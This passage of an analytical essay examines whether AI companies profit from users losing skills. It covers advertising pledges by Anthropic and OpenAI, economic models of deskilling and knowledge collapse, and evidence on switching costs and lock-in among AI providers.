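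A company that sells tokens doesn't necessarily profit from rambling answers. But the users in Zhong's paper choose a cap and pay for it in advance, so a longer answer earns the company nothing extra. This arrangement is closer to a subscription with limits than to an open-ended metered bill, where padding earns money until the customer notices it.

The result also changes if the seller can vary the quality of answers. In Zhong's example, quality falls as users approach their cap, except for the most patient users. The seller could do this by training one good model and then tuning it to get worse.

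The larger gap is that each user in the model asks a single question, so nothing they learn or forget affects what they buy later. The best assistant for these users is the one that finds answers fastest, by the measure of speed they care about. For the office worker, that would be the assistant that writes the formula.

### Anthropic's case against ads

Anthropic applied the argument about real help to advertising in February 2026. *Claude is a space to think* promised to keep ads out of conversations with Claude and gave the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress and habits. One that relied on ads would also have a reason to consider whether it could sell the user something.

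Anthropic objected even to ads that appear separately from the answers, because they would give a company a reason to increase how long and how often people use the assistant, when "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one." It also argued that these incentives tend to grow once a company includes ads in its revenue targets.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in promising to keep Claude ad-free. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* reports that the promise accompanied a television commercial aimed at rivals like OpenAI. In the commercial, an AI therapist gives a man bland advice about his mother and then promotes a paid dating app for meeting older women. Anthropic also had less to lose by refusing ads than a company with hundreds of millions of free users, because it earned most of its money from businesses.

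In its statement on ads, Anthropic says its revenue comes from business contracts and paid subscriptions. It doesn't mention that many of those contracts charge by use, so a short exchange often brings in less money than a long one. This pricing also gives Anthropic a reason to want more use, though that doesn't make it wrong about ads. The promise isn't unconditional either, since Anthropic said that if it needed to revisit the decision, it would be open about why.

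### OpenAI's promise about time spent

OpenAI made a similar argument about short conversations before it sold any ads. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes less time in the product as often "a sign it worked" and says the company cares more about whether users did what they came to do. It argues that users who get real help will want ChatGPT to do more for them and will subscribe. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

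In January 2026 OpenAI promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. If the company keeps these promises, it could spare free users needlessly long conversations.

The promise about time doesn't cover how often people come back. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI said it also paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because that showed ChatGPT was useful. By that measure, the office worker who asks for the same formula every month counts as a success, while one who has learned to write it counts only if they return with something else.

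OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time and for a broader range of tasks. The broader range suggests that they are finding new uses for it, but growing dependence would also make people return more often. Even a short visit is another chance to show an ad, so OpenAI could keep its promise about time and still profit from users who can't manage without ChatGPT.

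A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) described the promise about time as harder to keep than OpenAI's other promises about ads. When OpenAI began testing ads in February, its announcement ended with a list of what would "always remain true." The list included independent answers, private conversations and user control, but not the promise about time. The announcement also said that the test would put the January principles into practice, so the omission doesn't mean that OpenAI had dropped the promise.

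Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned that same day over the ads. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), she had deep reservations about the company's strategy, though she did not object to advertising itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports that she did not expect OpenAI to keep its promises.

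OpenAI had already changed its position on ads once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called them a "last resort" about two years earlier, as Tangermann noted in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. Both companies' statements describe intentions, and their finances could give either company a reason to change its plans.

### When showing an ad costs more than it earns

A company may also limit ads because they drive away people who would otherwise become subscribers. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a provider that decides whether to include an ad in each answer to a free user, who then reads the answer or goes elsewhere. In the model, ads bring in money immediately, but seeing many of them makes users more likely to leave the service. Ad-free answers earn nothing at first, but users who read enough of them eventually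 subscribe.

The provider should show an ad only when the immediate revenue at least matches the future revenue lost by showing it. Suppose an ad earns 4 cents if the user reads the answer, and users read half of the answers that contain ads. The ad then earns 2 cents on average. If leaving it out would raise the provider's expected later revenue from that user by 3 cents, the provider should leave it out. It should show fewer ads to the people who dislike them most, and more on questions that advertisers pay well for.

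In this model, a better rival gives the provider more reason to leave ads out. More users go elsewhere when they see an ad, so in the example the ad might now be worth only 1.6 cents. Zhang and colleagues also argue that ad-free answers become relatively more valuable in the long run, because users are harder to keep. But their result depends on an assumption about these long-run values, and the rival in the model never sets a price or reacts to the provider. A strong rival could also make free users less likely to stay whatever the provider does, in which case the provider might do better to take the ad money now.

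Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 users over 20 periods. A provider that always showed ads earned more at first but lost users faster and gained fewer subscribers. Never showing ads attracted the most subscribers but cost the most in the short term. The most profitable policy was in between. Switching to ad-free answers later did not make up for showing too many ads early.

The conclusion that rivals lead to fewer ads is compatible with Ichihashi and Kim's finding that rivals can make ad-funded services more addictive, because the two models cover different decisions. A company could show fewer ads to keep its users and still design the product to take up more of their time.

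The main version of the model also assumes that subscribers never cancel. With the discount rate used in the simulations, this makes a subscriber worth 20 times the profit from a single period. The provider treats free users well partly because it hopes to turn them into customers who never leave. Zhang and colleagues show that the same kind of rule still applies when subscribers can cancel, but they assume that subscribers with more experience of the assistant are less likely to cancel. That could be because they have learned how useful it is, or because they have forgotten how to work without it.

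## The case that users hand work over by choice and often gain by it

Some people who have forgotten how to work without an AI assistant don't miss the skill. People who own washing machines rarely keep washing clothes by hand, and hardly anyone blames the manufacturers for the lost skill. The third view of AI companies' incentives is that assistants are similar, in that users and their employers decide which skills are worth keeping and sellers supply what they ask for.

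### Specialization and extended minds

Everyone relies on skills they don't have. In an Atlantic essay that Bownds (2025) excerpted in *The Age of De-Skilling*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives the example of a pencil. No one person knows how to make one, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and other specialists. An office worker who leaves spreadsheet formulas to an assistant is arguably like someone who leaves their taxes to an accountant. If this frees two hours a month for other work at $40 an hour, a $20 monthly subscription leaves the worker $60 a month better off, even if they forget how to write a formula. That gain lasts only while help stays cheap, as pencils do because many companies sell them.

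The blogger carlolc argues in *No, AI won't deskill students* that "deskilling" should mean only the loss of an ability that people still need. Hardly anyone can do long division on paper with confidence now, but few people need to. It is harder to argue that few people need judgment. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) accepts that earlier tools often led people to reorganize and specialize their mental work without any general decline. But generative AI also explains, weighs evidence and recommends what to do, and people need those same abilities to decide when to trust it.

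Another defense comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a tool can be part of a person's mind. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* recounts their thought experiment about two people going to a museum in New York. Inga remembers the address. Otto, whose memory is impaired, looks it up in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers think Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street before he opens the notebook, just as Inga does before she recalls the address. If they are right, testing Otto without his notebook is a strange way to find out what he knows, and testing people without their AI assistant may be strange for the same reason.

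Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI, according to *Doom Researching* (2026). He thinks AI systems could in principle become part of how a person thinks, but only with "extended cognitive hygiene", his term for habits of checking that the work people hand over improves their thinking instead of degrading it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that generative AI doesn't meet the original conditions for an extended mind. Otto can trust his notebook automatically, but someone using a chatbot has to judge each answer. A user who has lost the relevant skill may have no good way to do that.

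Otto also owns the notebook, whereas a company can change an assistant, raise its price or withdraw it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that anyone who disrupts a system that people reason with needs a justification proportionate to what they cut off, even if the system only supports the mind and is not part of it. So although the extended-mind argument makes dependence look less like a defect in the user, it also makes the seller's power over the user look more serious.

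### Accepting a loss of skill knowingly

A user who foresees the loss of a skill may still decide that it is worth it. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, show how this can happen in a model where someone chooses what share of a worker's job to do with AI. The worker's output is

(1 − *u*)*S* + (*α* + *βS* − *γu*)*u*

where *S* is skill, measured by what the worker produces alone, and *u* is the share of AI use, from 0 to 1. The model splits the gain from AI in two. The first part, *α*, is the same whoever uses the tool. The second, *βS*, grows with the user's expertise. The last term, *γu*, makes each further bit of AI use less valuable, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

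Drafting a report from a template has a high *α* and a low *β*, since a senior partner gets little more out of the tool than a new associate does. Advising a client on strategy has a low *α* and a high *β*. Both tasks can use the same AI model, so *α* and *β* describe a way of working, not a product.

Skill moves gradually toward a level set by how much the worker still practices. An analyst who does half the job with AI ends up with half the skill they could have had.

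Suppose a worker at full skill produces 1 unit a year, and *α*, *β* and *γ* are all 1. Setting *β* to 1 means that AI helps everyone equally. Skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3 a year and the worker discounts the future at 10% a year, as in some of Caosun and Aral's illustrations. The worker does best by using AI for an eighth of the job. Output jumps to about 1.11, then declines as skill fades. It falls below 1 after about seven years and eventually settles at 0.98. The worker ends up permanently a little less productive than before AI, but values the early gains more than the later loss.

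This worker has already taken deskilling into account, so a warning about it would not change their decision. The sole seller's customers, by contrast, paid too much because they didn't look ahead.

When *β* is high, expertise matters more, so heavy AI use is more likely to leave people better off in the long run. When *β* is below 1, the least skilled workers gain most from AI, use it most and get the least practice. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, workers who start with less than a third of their potential skill eventually lose all of it, while those who start above that level reach their full potential.

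In this model, a worker who chooses how much to use AI never ends up worse off over their whole career than if AI didn't exist, because they could always have refused it. Caosun and Aral call it an "augmentation trap" when the worker does end up worse off, which can happen when a manager chooses. In their example, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 26%, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The worker's skill settles at about three-quarters of its potential instead of 86%. The manager gets most of the early gains and leaves before most of the loss occurs.

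Workers may also value a skill for reasons the employer ignores, such as side projects or the chance of another job. A software engineer in a city with many employers has more to lose from deskilling than one in a company town, and more power to resist it.

In the model, using AI always takes away practice and never teaches anything. But a programmer who writes less code may get better at designing systems, and if that skill is useful and lasting, the trade could be better than it looks in the model.

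### Employers who need people as a backup

An employer also has a reason to preserve skill, because AI sometimes fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms its employees when it works. Involving employees lowers output today but leaves the firm with more capable people when the AI is down.

This may not be reason enough to keep the skill. Suppose an AI completes 90 tasks a day but fails one day in ten, when a worker has to take over. The worker can complete 60 tasks a day with regular practice but only 30 without it. If practice means working without the AI for a fifth of each of the other nine days, it reduces output by 6 tasks on each of those days, or 5.4 a day on average. Losing the skill reduces output by 30 tasks one day in ten, or 3 a day on average. The firm therefore gets more done by letting the skill fade, although the worker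 loses half their ability to do the job alone.

In Singh and colleagues' model, firms whose workers can't leave give the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to learn. If workers can leave and pay is standardized, a firm can attract people by offering jobs that build skill. These jobs appeal most to workers who are already quite skilled, so the firm may shift practice from beginners to them.

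The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that competitive firms won't pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere. Singh and colleagues find that the possibility of leaving reduces a firm's investment in skill when workers give little thought to how much each job would teach them, but firms may invest more when workers care a lot about learning. Employers are therefore more likely to protect skill where people choose jobs partly for what they will learn.

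### When AI is a temptation

So far the worker has done whatever they judged best. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, instead consider a junior researcher who finds it hard to resist quick rewards. A short-term project brings a reward now, while a long-term project brings a larger one later. AI makes either project more likely to succeed while the researcher is unskilled, but the researcher builds skill only by working without it.

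Having AI available can't hurt the researcher if they have no self-control problem, because they can ignore it. If they do have a self-control problem, AI can do harm even if they never use it, because resisting it takes effort. In the model, that effort is proportional to the square of the immediate reward the researcher gives up.

Suppose an unskilled researcher has a 40% chance of success alone and 80% with AI. Success is worth 1 immediately on the short-term project, or the equivalent of 3 today on the long-term one. If the multiple is 1 and there is no AI, working alone on the long-term project is worth 1.04, which is 1.2 minus 0.16 for resisting a quick reward worth 0.4. With AI available, the quick reward is worth 0.8, so the deduction for resisting it rises to 0.64 and working alone on the long-term project is worth only 0.56.

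A patient researcher in this example still works alone, because each later period is worth 2 if they become skilled, compared with 1.76 if they rely on AI. Having AI available doesn't change their choices and only makes the first period harder, so they would be better off if they couldn't use it until they had learned.

Fudenberg and Levine identify four ways AI can change what an unskilled researcher does:

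| Effect | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Blowing off | Does the long-term project alone | Has AI do the long-term project and doesn't learn |
| Discouragement | Does the long-term project alone | Has AI do a short-term project |
| Reversal | Does the long-term project alone | Does a short-term project alone |
| Encouragement | Does the long-term project alone but stays unskilled | Works alone and becomes skilled |

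Surprisingly, becoming skilled also increases temptation, because a skilled researcher is certain to succeed at the short-term project. Suppose an unskilled researcher has a 50% chance of success alone and 90% with AI, the long-term project is worth 4, and resisting temptation lowers the payoff by 3.5 times the square of the reward given up. Without AI, staying unskilled is worth 1.125 a period and being skilled is worth 1, so the researcher stays unskilled. With AI, staying unskilled is worth at most 0.9, so a patient researcher becomes skilled but is worse off than without AI, getting 1 a period instead of 1.125.

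This suggests that a test showing improved skill wouldn't prove that AI had helped the user. But the model isn't based on data, and the reversal depends on the assumption that the difficulty of resisting rises at an increasing rate as the temptation grows. The AI in the model also does either the whole task or none of it, so the results don't apply to an assistant that teaches.

### How individual choices could wear away shared knowledge

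A choice that makes sense for each person can still be bad for everyone collectively. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people whose decisions require two kinds of knowledge. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge of how stocks and bonds work, as well as knowledge of their own plans and tolerance for risk. In the model, knowing your own situation is worthless without general knowledge.

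Studying a problem can benefit both the person who studies it and other people. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system and can also post the solution online. In the model, people ignore the benefit to others when they decide how much to study, because they gain little from it themselves.

AI gives people advice about their own situation, which was their main reason to study. Their decisions improve at first, but they add less to the general knowledge that everyone uses. That knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases or financial products appear. If *X* is the precision of general knowledge and *E* is everyone's total effort, then the next generation's precision follows from

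1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *λE*) + *Σ*²

where *λ* is how much each unit of effort adds and *Σ*² is how much the world changes in the meantime.

The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when studying becomes less rewarding. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, better AI lowers general knowledge but can't trap it at zero. If effort falls by more than 4%, there is a tipping point below which people know too little for studying to be worthwhile, so they study less and the next generation knows even less. More accurate AI raises this tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy general knowledge disappears whatever its starting level. Welfare is highest at some intermediate accuracy, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting how accurate AI advice can be.

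A response of more than 4% is very strong. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the paper, notes that in professions with mandatory training, AI would erode shared knowledge but not eliminate it. The main version of the model also assumes that AI supplies no general knowledge, although people already ask chatbots how bonds work. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that when AI produces some general knowledge itself, the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge rather than none.

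Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out older people, since everyone in it lives for one period and has the same reasons to learn. Real societies have overlapping generations, including experienced people who pass on and check knowledge because they care about their families, apprentices or reputations. Better AI advice doesn't remove those reasons, so experienced people would keep adding to general knowledge even if beginners stopped studying.

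Robbins is right that this would rule out a complete collapse. But a small contribution from the older generation would raise the minimum level of knowledge only slightly, and society could still get stuck at a low level. The older generation also has to be replaced by people who learned the same things.

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models that problem with overlapping generations and experts of differing skill. Novices learn by doing routine work alongside experts and accept lower wages in return. When firms automate that work, experts gain but novices lose the chance to learn, and the market automates more than is good for society. Ide estimates that automating 5% of entry-level tasks would reduce American growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30% would reduce it by 0.35 points. In the second case, output would be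 about 7% higher after ten years but about 20% lower after a century. These rough calculations leave out new kinds of junior jobs and any new ideas that AI helps people find, but they suggest that the problem remains when a model includes older generations.

*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models workers over whole careers and assumes that what they do affects the quality of AI. Skilled people working by themselves produce new information for AI to learn from, while people who delegate mostly repeat information it already has. People use AI too much because nobody bears the full harm of the poor data they add. As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, where people start determines whether they end up skilled or dependent on AI.

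Cai fits the model to wage growth and job turnover from before AI. When all new workers start with little skill, average AI use is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. A planner who took the shared data into account would reduce it to 0.39. The planner would still leave some workers fully dependent, because they couldn't rebuild their skill within a career. The planner's policy raises lifetime welfare by 11.8% in the long run, but by only about 0.3% after counting the output lost while people relearn.

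The argument is weaker where computers can check results, as in formal mathematics, because AI can then improve with less human data. Where the argument holds, AI companies have their own reason to want skilled users. But that reason may be weak for any one company if it learns from data that everyone produces and competitors can also use.

### When choice stops being a defense

If most users prefer answers to lessons, even a seller that doesn't want to weaken their skills will supply answers, because insisting on lessons would drive customers away. The seller would be more clearly to blame if users wanted to learn and it made learning harder.

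In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues that the market is partly to blame because it rewards advice that a company can tailor and sell but gives people too little reason to check and share knowledge. This criticism of market incentives would apply even if every seller meant well.

The appeal to choice also depends on people knowing what they are giving up, which they can't see from monthly results. Caosun and Aral note that vendor demonstrations tend to favor tools that use up skill, because tools that preserve it also raise output at first, but often by less. A seller might see more than its customers, for example if its records show someone asking for the same formula every month. If it found that users were losing skills they wanted to keep, it could no longer defend itself by saying they had chosen to lose them.

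Singh and colleagues cite a study by Poulidis and others in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood the long-term harm. Someone working at midnight before a deadline may ask for help they would not have chosen a week earlier. A seller could respect both wishes by letting users set limits in advance, although this might reduce usage.

Choice is a particularly weak defense when the user is a child. An accountant who stops writing formulas knows roughly what that skill was worth, but a ten-year-old who has never written an essay doesn't know what learning to write one is worth. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) contrasts using a pocket calculator, which seems harmless, with having a language model write one's first academic essay. It draws on philosophers' work on the aims of education to argue that people should avoid losing certain fundamental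 skills. Parents and schools already make children learn things they wouldn't choose to learn, so a company can't justify giving a child finished homework by saying that the child asked for it.

At work, the person who uses the assistant often didn't choose it. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that employers are making AI use a basic expectation, and the leaderboards at Meta and Amazon ranked employees by their AI use. As a result, an employee may lose a skill they would have preferred to keep.

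## How costly it is to leave an AI assistant

When users have a good rival to turn to, a seller can make extra money from their lost skill only if switching is expensive or difficult. So the first two views of AI companies' incentives disagree partly about the size of these barriers, which can be measured. Researchers have measured them much better for software developers than for ordinary users.

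### What users and firms leave behind

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can remember what they learn about a user across conversations. In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) calls this memory "the most potent lock-in mechanism so far created" and argues that its value grows faster than the amount stored. The main evidence is Brcic's own experience of coming to prefer the assistant with the longest shared history for complex tasks. Brcic leaves measuring switching costs to later work.

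In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) point out that users forget most of what they told an assistant, while the company can keep all of it. A user who wants to leave may be unable to reconstruct that history without the assistant. Dorri and Zwick think this gives the company power even if it never uses the records against anyone, and more power when one assistant covers work, health and social life. They have no data on how many people stay for this reason.

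The cost may be modest for our office worker. Suppose the assistant has stored the company's region codes and the boss's preferred table layout, and setting up a rival with the same information would take two hours. If the worker's time is worth $40 an hour, switching costs $80. At a saving of $5 a month, a cheaper rival would take 16 months to recover that cost, so the worker might reasonably stay.

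Firms have more to replace than individual users do when they switch AI assistants. Fideres, an economics consultancy, lists workflows, connectors to other software, customized agents and staff's familiarity with one company's tools. It compares these ties to firms' reliance on SAP's business software, which they rarely abandon because they have spent years customizing it and training people to use it. Sellers partly control how hard it is to switch. According to Fideres, Microsoft's Copilot works in real time inside Windows, Teams and Office, while rival assistants that connect from outside can mostly only read what is there.

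AI could also make it easier for firms to switch providers. Fideres suggests that models may learn to convert workflows and connectors from one company's system to another's, and that firms can run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers. A minimum-spend contract ties a customer to a provider only until a known date. Some users are attached to a particular model, as the protests over OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o showed, and may not leave for a lower price.

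### People who already use several assistants

Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, asked ten people in their twenties to log their use of AI assistants for four days and then interviewed them. All ten regularly used at least two assistants, but each had a main one for a given kind of work and used others to check answers, polish writing or do specialized tasks.

Participants carried work from one assistant to another. One pasted Claude's answers into ChatGPT and asked for counterarguments. But those who switched partway through a task had to explain its goals and limits again, and four people sometimes stayed with a familiar assistant because giving a new one their background seemed like too much trouble. A wildlife photographer kept using Gemini for birdwatching because it already had information about the hobby, and guessed that giving Claude the same information could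 take a whole day.

Habit mattered too. Three participants still relied on first impressions, including one who trusted Claude with writing because ChatGPT had once seemed showy. But a computer science student said they switched as soon as a new model did better on benchmarks.

The study can't show how common any of this is. Six of the ten participants were graduate students, and Pyo and colleagues recruited only people who already used more than one assistant, which excluded anyone too settled with one to try a second. They also didn't ask how much more people would pay to avoid starting again.

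### What it costs to move a long conversation

Developers who pay by the token incur a cost when they move a conversation to a rival model. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (November 2026), Lu, Lin and colleagues sent identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had recently processed them and to a Qwen model that had not, with 20 rounds at each of three lengths. The Qwen model cost 13 to 26 times as much.

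Most of that large price difference reflects a discount for staying with the same provider. Whenever someone adds a message to a long conversation, the model has to process everything that came before. A provider can cache its earlier processing and reuse it, and it then charges much less for the repeated text. When Lu and colleagues sent the same histories to DeepSeek without a usable cache, moving to Qwen was cheaper.

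| Length of history | Qwen's charge compared with DeepSeek's cached charge | Qwen's charge compared with DeepSeek's uncached charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1,225% higher | 46.8% lower |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,412% higher | 44.3% lower |
| 200,000 tokens | 2,529% higher | 44.2% lower |

The cache discount also reflects a real saving for the provider. Lu and colleagues ran a small model on a laptop graphics card and found that, with a history of about 65,000 tokens, a cached request took 0.2 seconds instead of 48 seconds and cost 237 times less to serve. A large commercial system would have different costs, but it would also save money by not reprocessing the history.

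The sums are also tiny. At the list prices in the study, sending the longest history to DeepSeek costs about a tenth of a cent with its cache and nearly 6 cents without it, while sending it to Qwen costs about 3 cents. A firm that moved 10,000 such conversations would pay Qwen around $300. It would pay this once, because Qwen's cache would then cut the price of the repeated text by seven-eighths. A customer who stays also pays the full rate whenever the provider has cleared its cache.

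Lu and colleagues propose a discount that would carry over when a conversation moves to a new provider, but no company offers one. Under one setting they tested, the discount would cut the first charge by about 20% for a history built up over ten rounds. For the longest history, it would save less than a cent.

The wait may deter people from switching more than the price does. With the longest history, Qwen took 71 seconds to begin its first answer and 41 seconds once its cache was working. DeepSeek took 4 seconds without a cache and 1.5 seconds with one. Most of that gap comes from Qwen being slow, so a customer could avoid it by choosing a faster rival.

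The experiment measured charges and delays but not whether the new model does the job as well. Other tests in the same study suggest that results depend heavily on the information a user brings along. In 100 invented records of AI agents at work, deleting any single early observation cut the success rate from 100% to 1% or less. In legal contracts, replacing the passage that contained the answer with a summary hurt quality almost as much as replacing it with irrelevant text, while summarizing everything except that passage did almost no harm.

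These results apply to tools that import memory from a rival assistant. Claude's import tool lets a user ask their old assistant to write out what it remembers, then paste the result into Claude. A short list may be enough to carry over someone's job and preferred style, but it could easily miss an old detail that a long project depends on, and the user may not notice until something goes wrong.

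### What developers do when switching is easy

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one connection, so switching models may require little more than changing the model's name in their code. If customers there stay with one company's models, the work of integrating another is unlikely to be the reason.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that customers often didn't stay with one company. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025. By December, the ten most popular models handled about 60% of tokens, and none of them had existed in February. But the market was growing quickly, so a company could lose its lead without losing any customers.

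Usage around individual releases shows more clearly who switched. Demirer and colleagues compared usage in the 20 days before and after major launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed. This looks like loyalty to Anthropic, although many customers were programmers who may have thought Claude wrote better code. When Google released the cheap, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, total use grew and no rival visibly lost customers.

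An earlier analysis by Fradkin (2025) found that apps commonly used several models at once. Firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud service seem to rely more on a single model. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still used one model for over 90% of their work on the service. Demirer and colleagues think they were mostly experimenting.

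Azure's customers mainly used OpenAI models in that period, so a firm with two models may have been dealing with only one developer. It might also have used Claude through another service, which the data would not show. Even a firm that gives a second model only 5% of its tasks has done some of the work of switching, and knowing that the alternative runs helps it renegotiate its main contract.

Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open-weight model and found that a 10% lower price increased use by about 11%. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, perhaps because expensive models are often better.

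Even 11% is a weak response when the hosts run the same model. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter chooses the host for some customers. But if many developers don't switch to a cheaper host when the model and connection stay the same, some of what looks like lock-in elsewhere may be inattention.

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as a new closed model from xAI became popular. Demirer and colleagues suggest that buyers stay with closed models because benchmarks miss some differences in quality, or because they worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar name. These customers may therefore be able to switch easily but prefer not to.

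*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, uses data from August 2025 to February 2026 to estimate where customers go when a price changes. It groups each company's models into flagship, balanced and cheap products. When one product's price rose 10%, use of another product in the same category (open or closed) rose by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other category rose by less than 0.1%. On these estimates, cheap open models put little pressure on the price of closed ones, and closed models mostly compete with each other.

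Lisk also estimated that a 10% price rise would reduce a product's use by about 8%. At that rate, a seller would increase its revenue by charging more, so either sellers were deliberately keeping prices low or the estimate is wrong. The estimate could well be wrong, because Lisk had to assume how much AI use happened outside OpenRouter's main models. Assuming a smaller market raised the loss of use to about 11%, enough for the price rise to slightly reduce revenue. The estimate also covers only weekly changes, and firms may take months to switch products.

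Businesses outside OpenRouter have also switched AI providers, or at least added new ones. In April 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported by Axios. A firm can pay both, so this doesn't show how many left OpenAI. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating."

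### Whether low prices have turned into high ones

Prices for the same AI capability have fallen steeply so far, though they should eventually rise if AI companies are charging little at first and more once customers are stuck. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report a fall of about the same size in the 2026 journal version.

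Not every customer gets these savings. Closed models mostly keep their launch price for as long as they are sold, and new versions often cost the same as the ones they replace. The average price paid on OpenRouter therefore stayed fairly steady through 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Customers who kept upgrading got much better models for the same money.

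The main concern is customers who can't upgrade. Suppose a firm built its invoicing around a model in 2023 and has paid $10,000 a year for it since. An equally capable model now costs $1,000 a year, but switching means rewriting and retesting the whole system for $20,000. Switching would save only $18,000 over two years, so the firm stays, and the seller can keep charging the 2023 price even though the market price has fallen.

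A seller can gain in the same way when its costs fall, by keeping savings that stronger competition would have forced it to pass on to customers. This may be why Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose sharply, but the company may also have used its computers more fully, or customers may have chosen more profitable products. Comparing profit per token from new and long-standing customers would help to tell these explanations apart, since lock-in should let a seller earn more from those who have built the most around its models.

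Some bills have gone up because of computing costs. Microsoft's GitHub began moving its coding assistant, Copilot, toward metered billing in June 2025, when it limited how many requests subscribers could send to more expensive models and charged 4 cents for each extra request. If a $10 subscriber's requests cost $35 to serve, the seller has to charge that person more, limit their use or lose money, however easily they could leave. A price rise that exploited lock-in would raise bills for long-standing customers even if they cost little to serve.

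In practice the two can be hard to separate, because the heaviest users may also be the most dependent. Under metered pricing, a programmer who can no longer work without the assistant pays the most, even if the seller charges only what the computing costs. A sign of exploitation would be a growing gap between the price of a request and the cost of serving it while rivals' prices aren't rising.

Free plans for students look more like the low-price first stage. In spring 2025 OpenAI gave college students in the United States and Canada free access to ChatGPT Plus until the end of May, and Google offered American students a paid plan free for about a year. Students are forming work habits that could last for decades, and some will use an assistant for tasks they have never learned to do alone. But companies also give students discounts because students have little money, as cinemas do. A seller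 could find out which explanation fits by checking whether students who got the offer later paid more, or canceled less, than similar students who just missed it.

### What investors learn about retention

Anthropic's figures for investors look at first like strong evidence of lock-in. Sacra, a research firm, puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900% as of September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together paying about nine times as much as they had then.

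The figure is a weak measure of how many customers stayed, because higher spending by some can offset the loss of others. If 100 customers each paid $1,000 last year, 40 of them left, and the other 60 now pay $15,000 each, net revenue retention is still 900%. A better measure would leave out spending increases and count only how much of last year's revenue the company kept.

According to the same accounts, customers spending at least $100,000 a year supplied 74% of revenue over twelve months, so their departure would matter most. They averaged about $2.2 million each, while around 40 million smaller customers averaged roughly $230. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. These firms probably have the most workflows to rebuild if they leave, but they also have the most to gain from a lower price and can pay engineers to do it.

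In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes says Anthropic needs to become so deeply integrated into its customers' work that it would be "almost impossible to switch." He calls this a hurdle, which implies that Anthropic had not yet achieved it. At least some of the people who advise investors therefore see switching costs as something to build, though Anthropic's large customers presumably see them differently.

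In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors it expects to lose to rivals unless its AI speeds up its own research. A company confident that its customers were stuck would have less to fear from a rival's better model. But companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence about how easily customers can leave.

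Even if Anthropic had market power, it would not be obliged to use it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and has to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. That gives its managers a legal reason to be fair to customers who can't easily switch, but the managers decide what is fair.

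### A test of memory and prices

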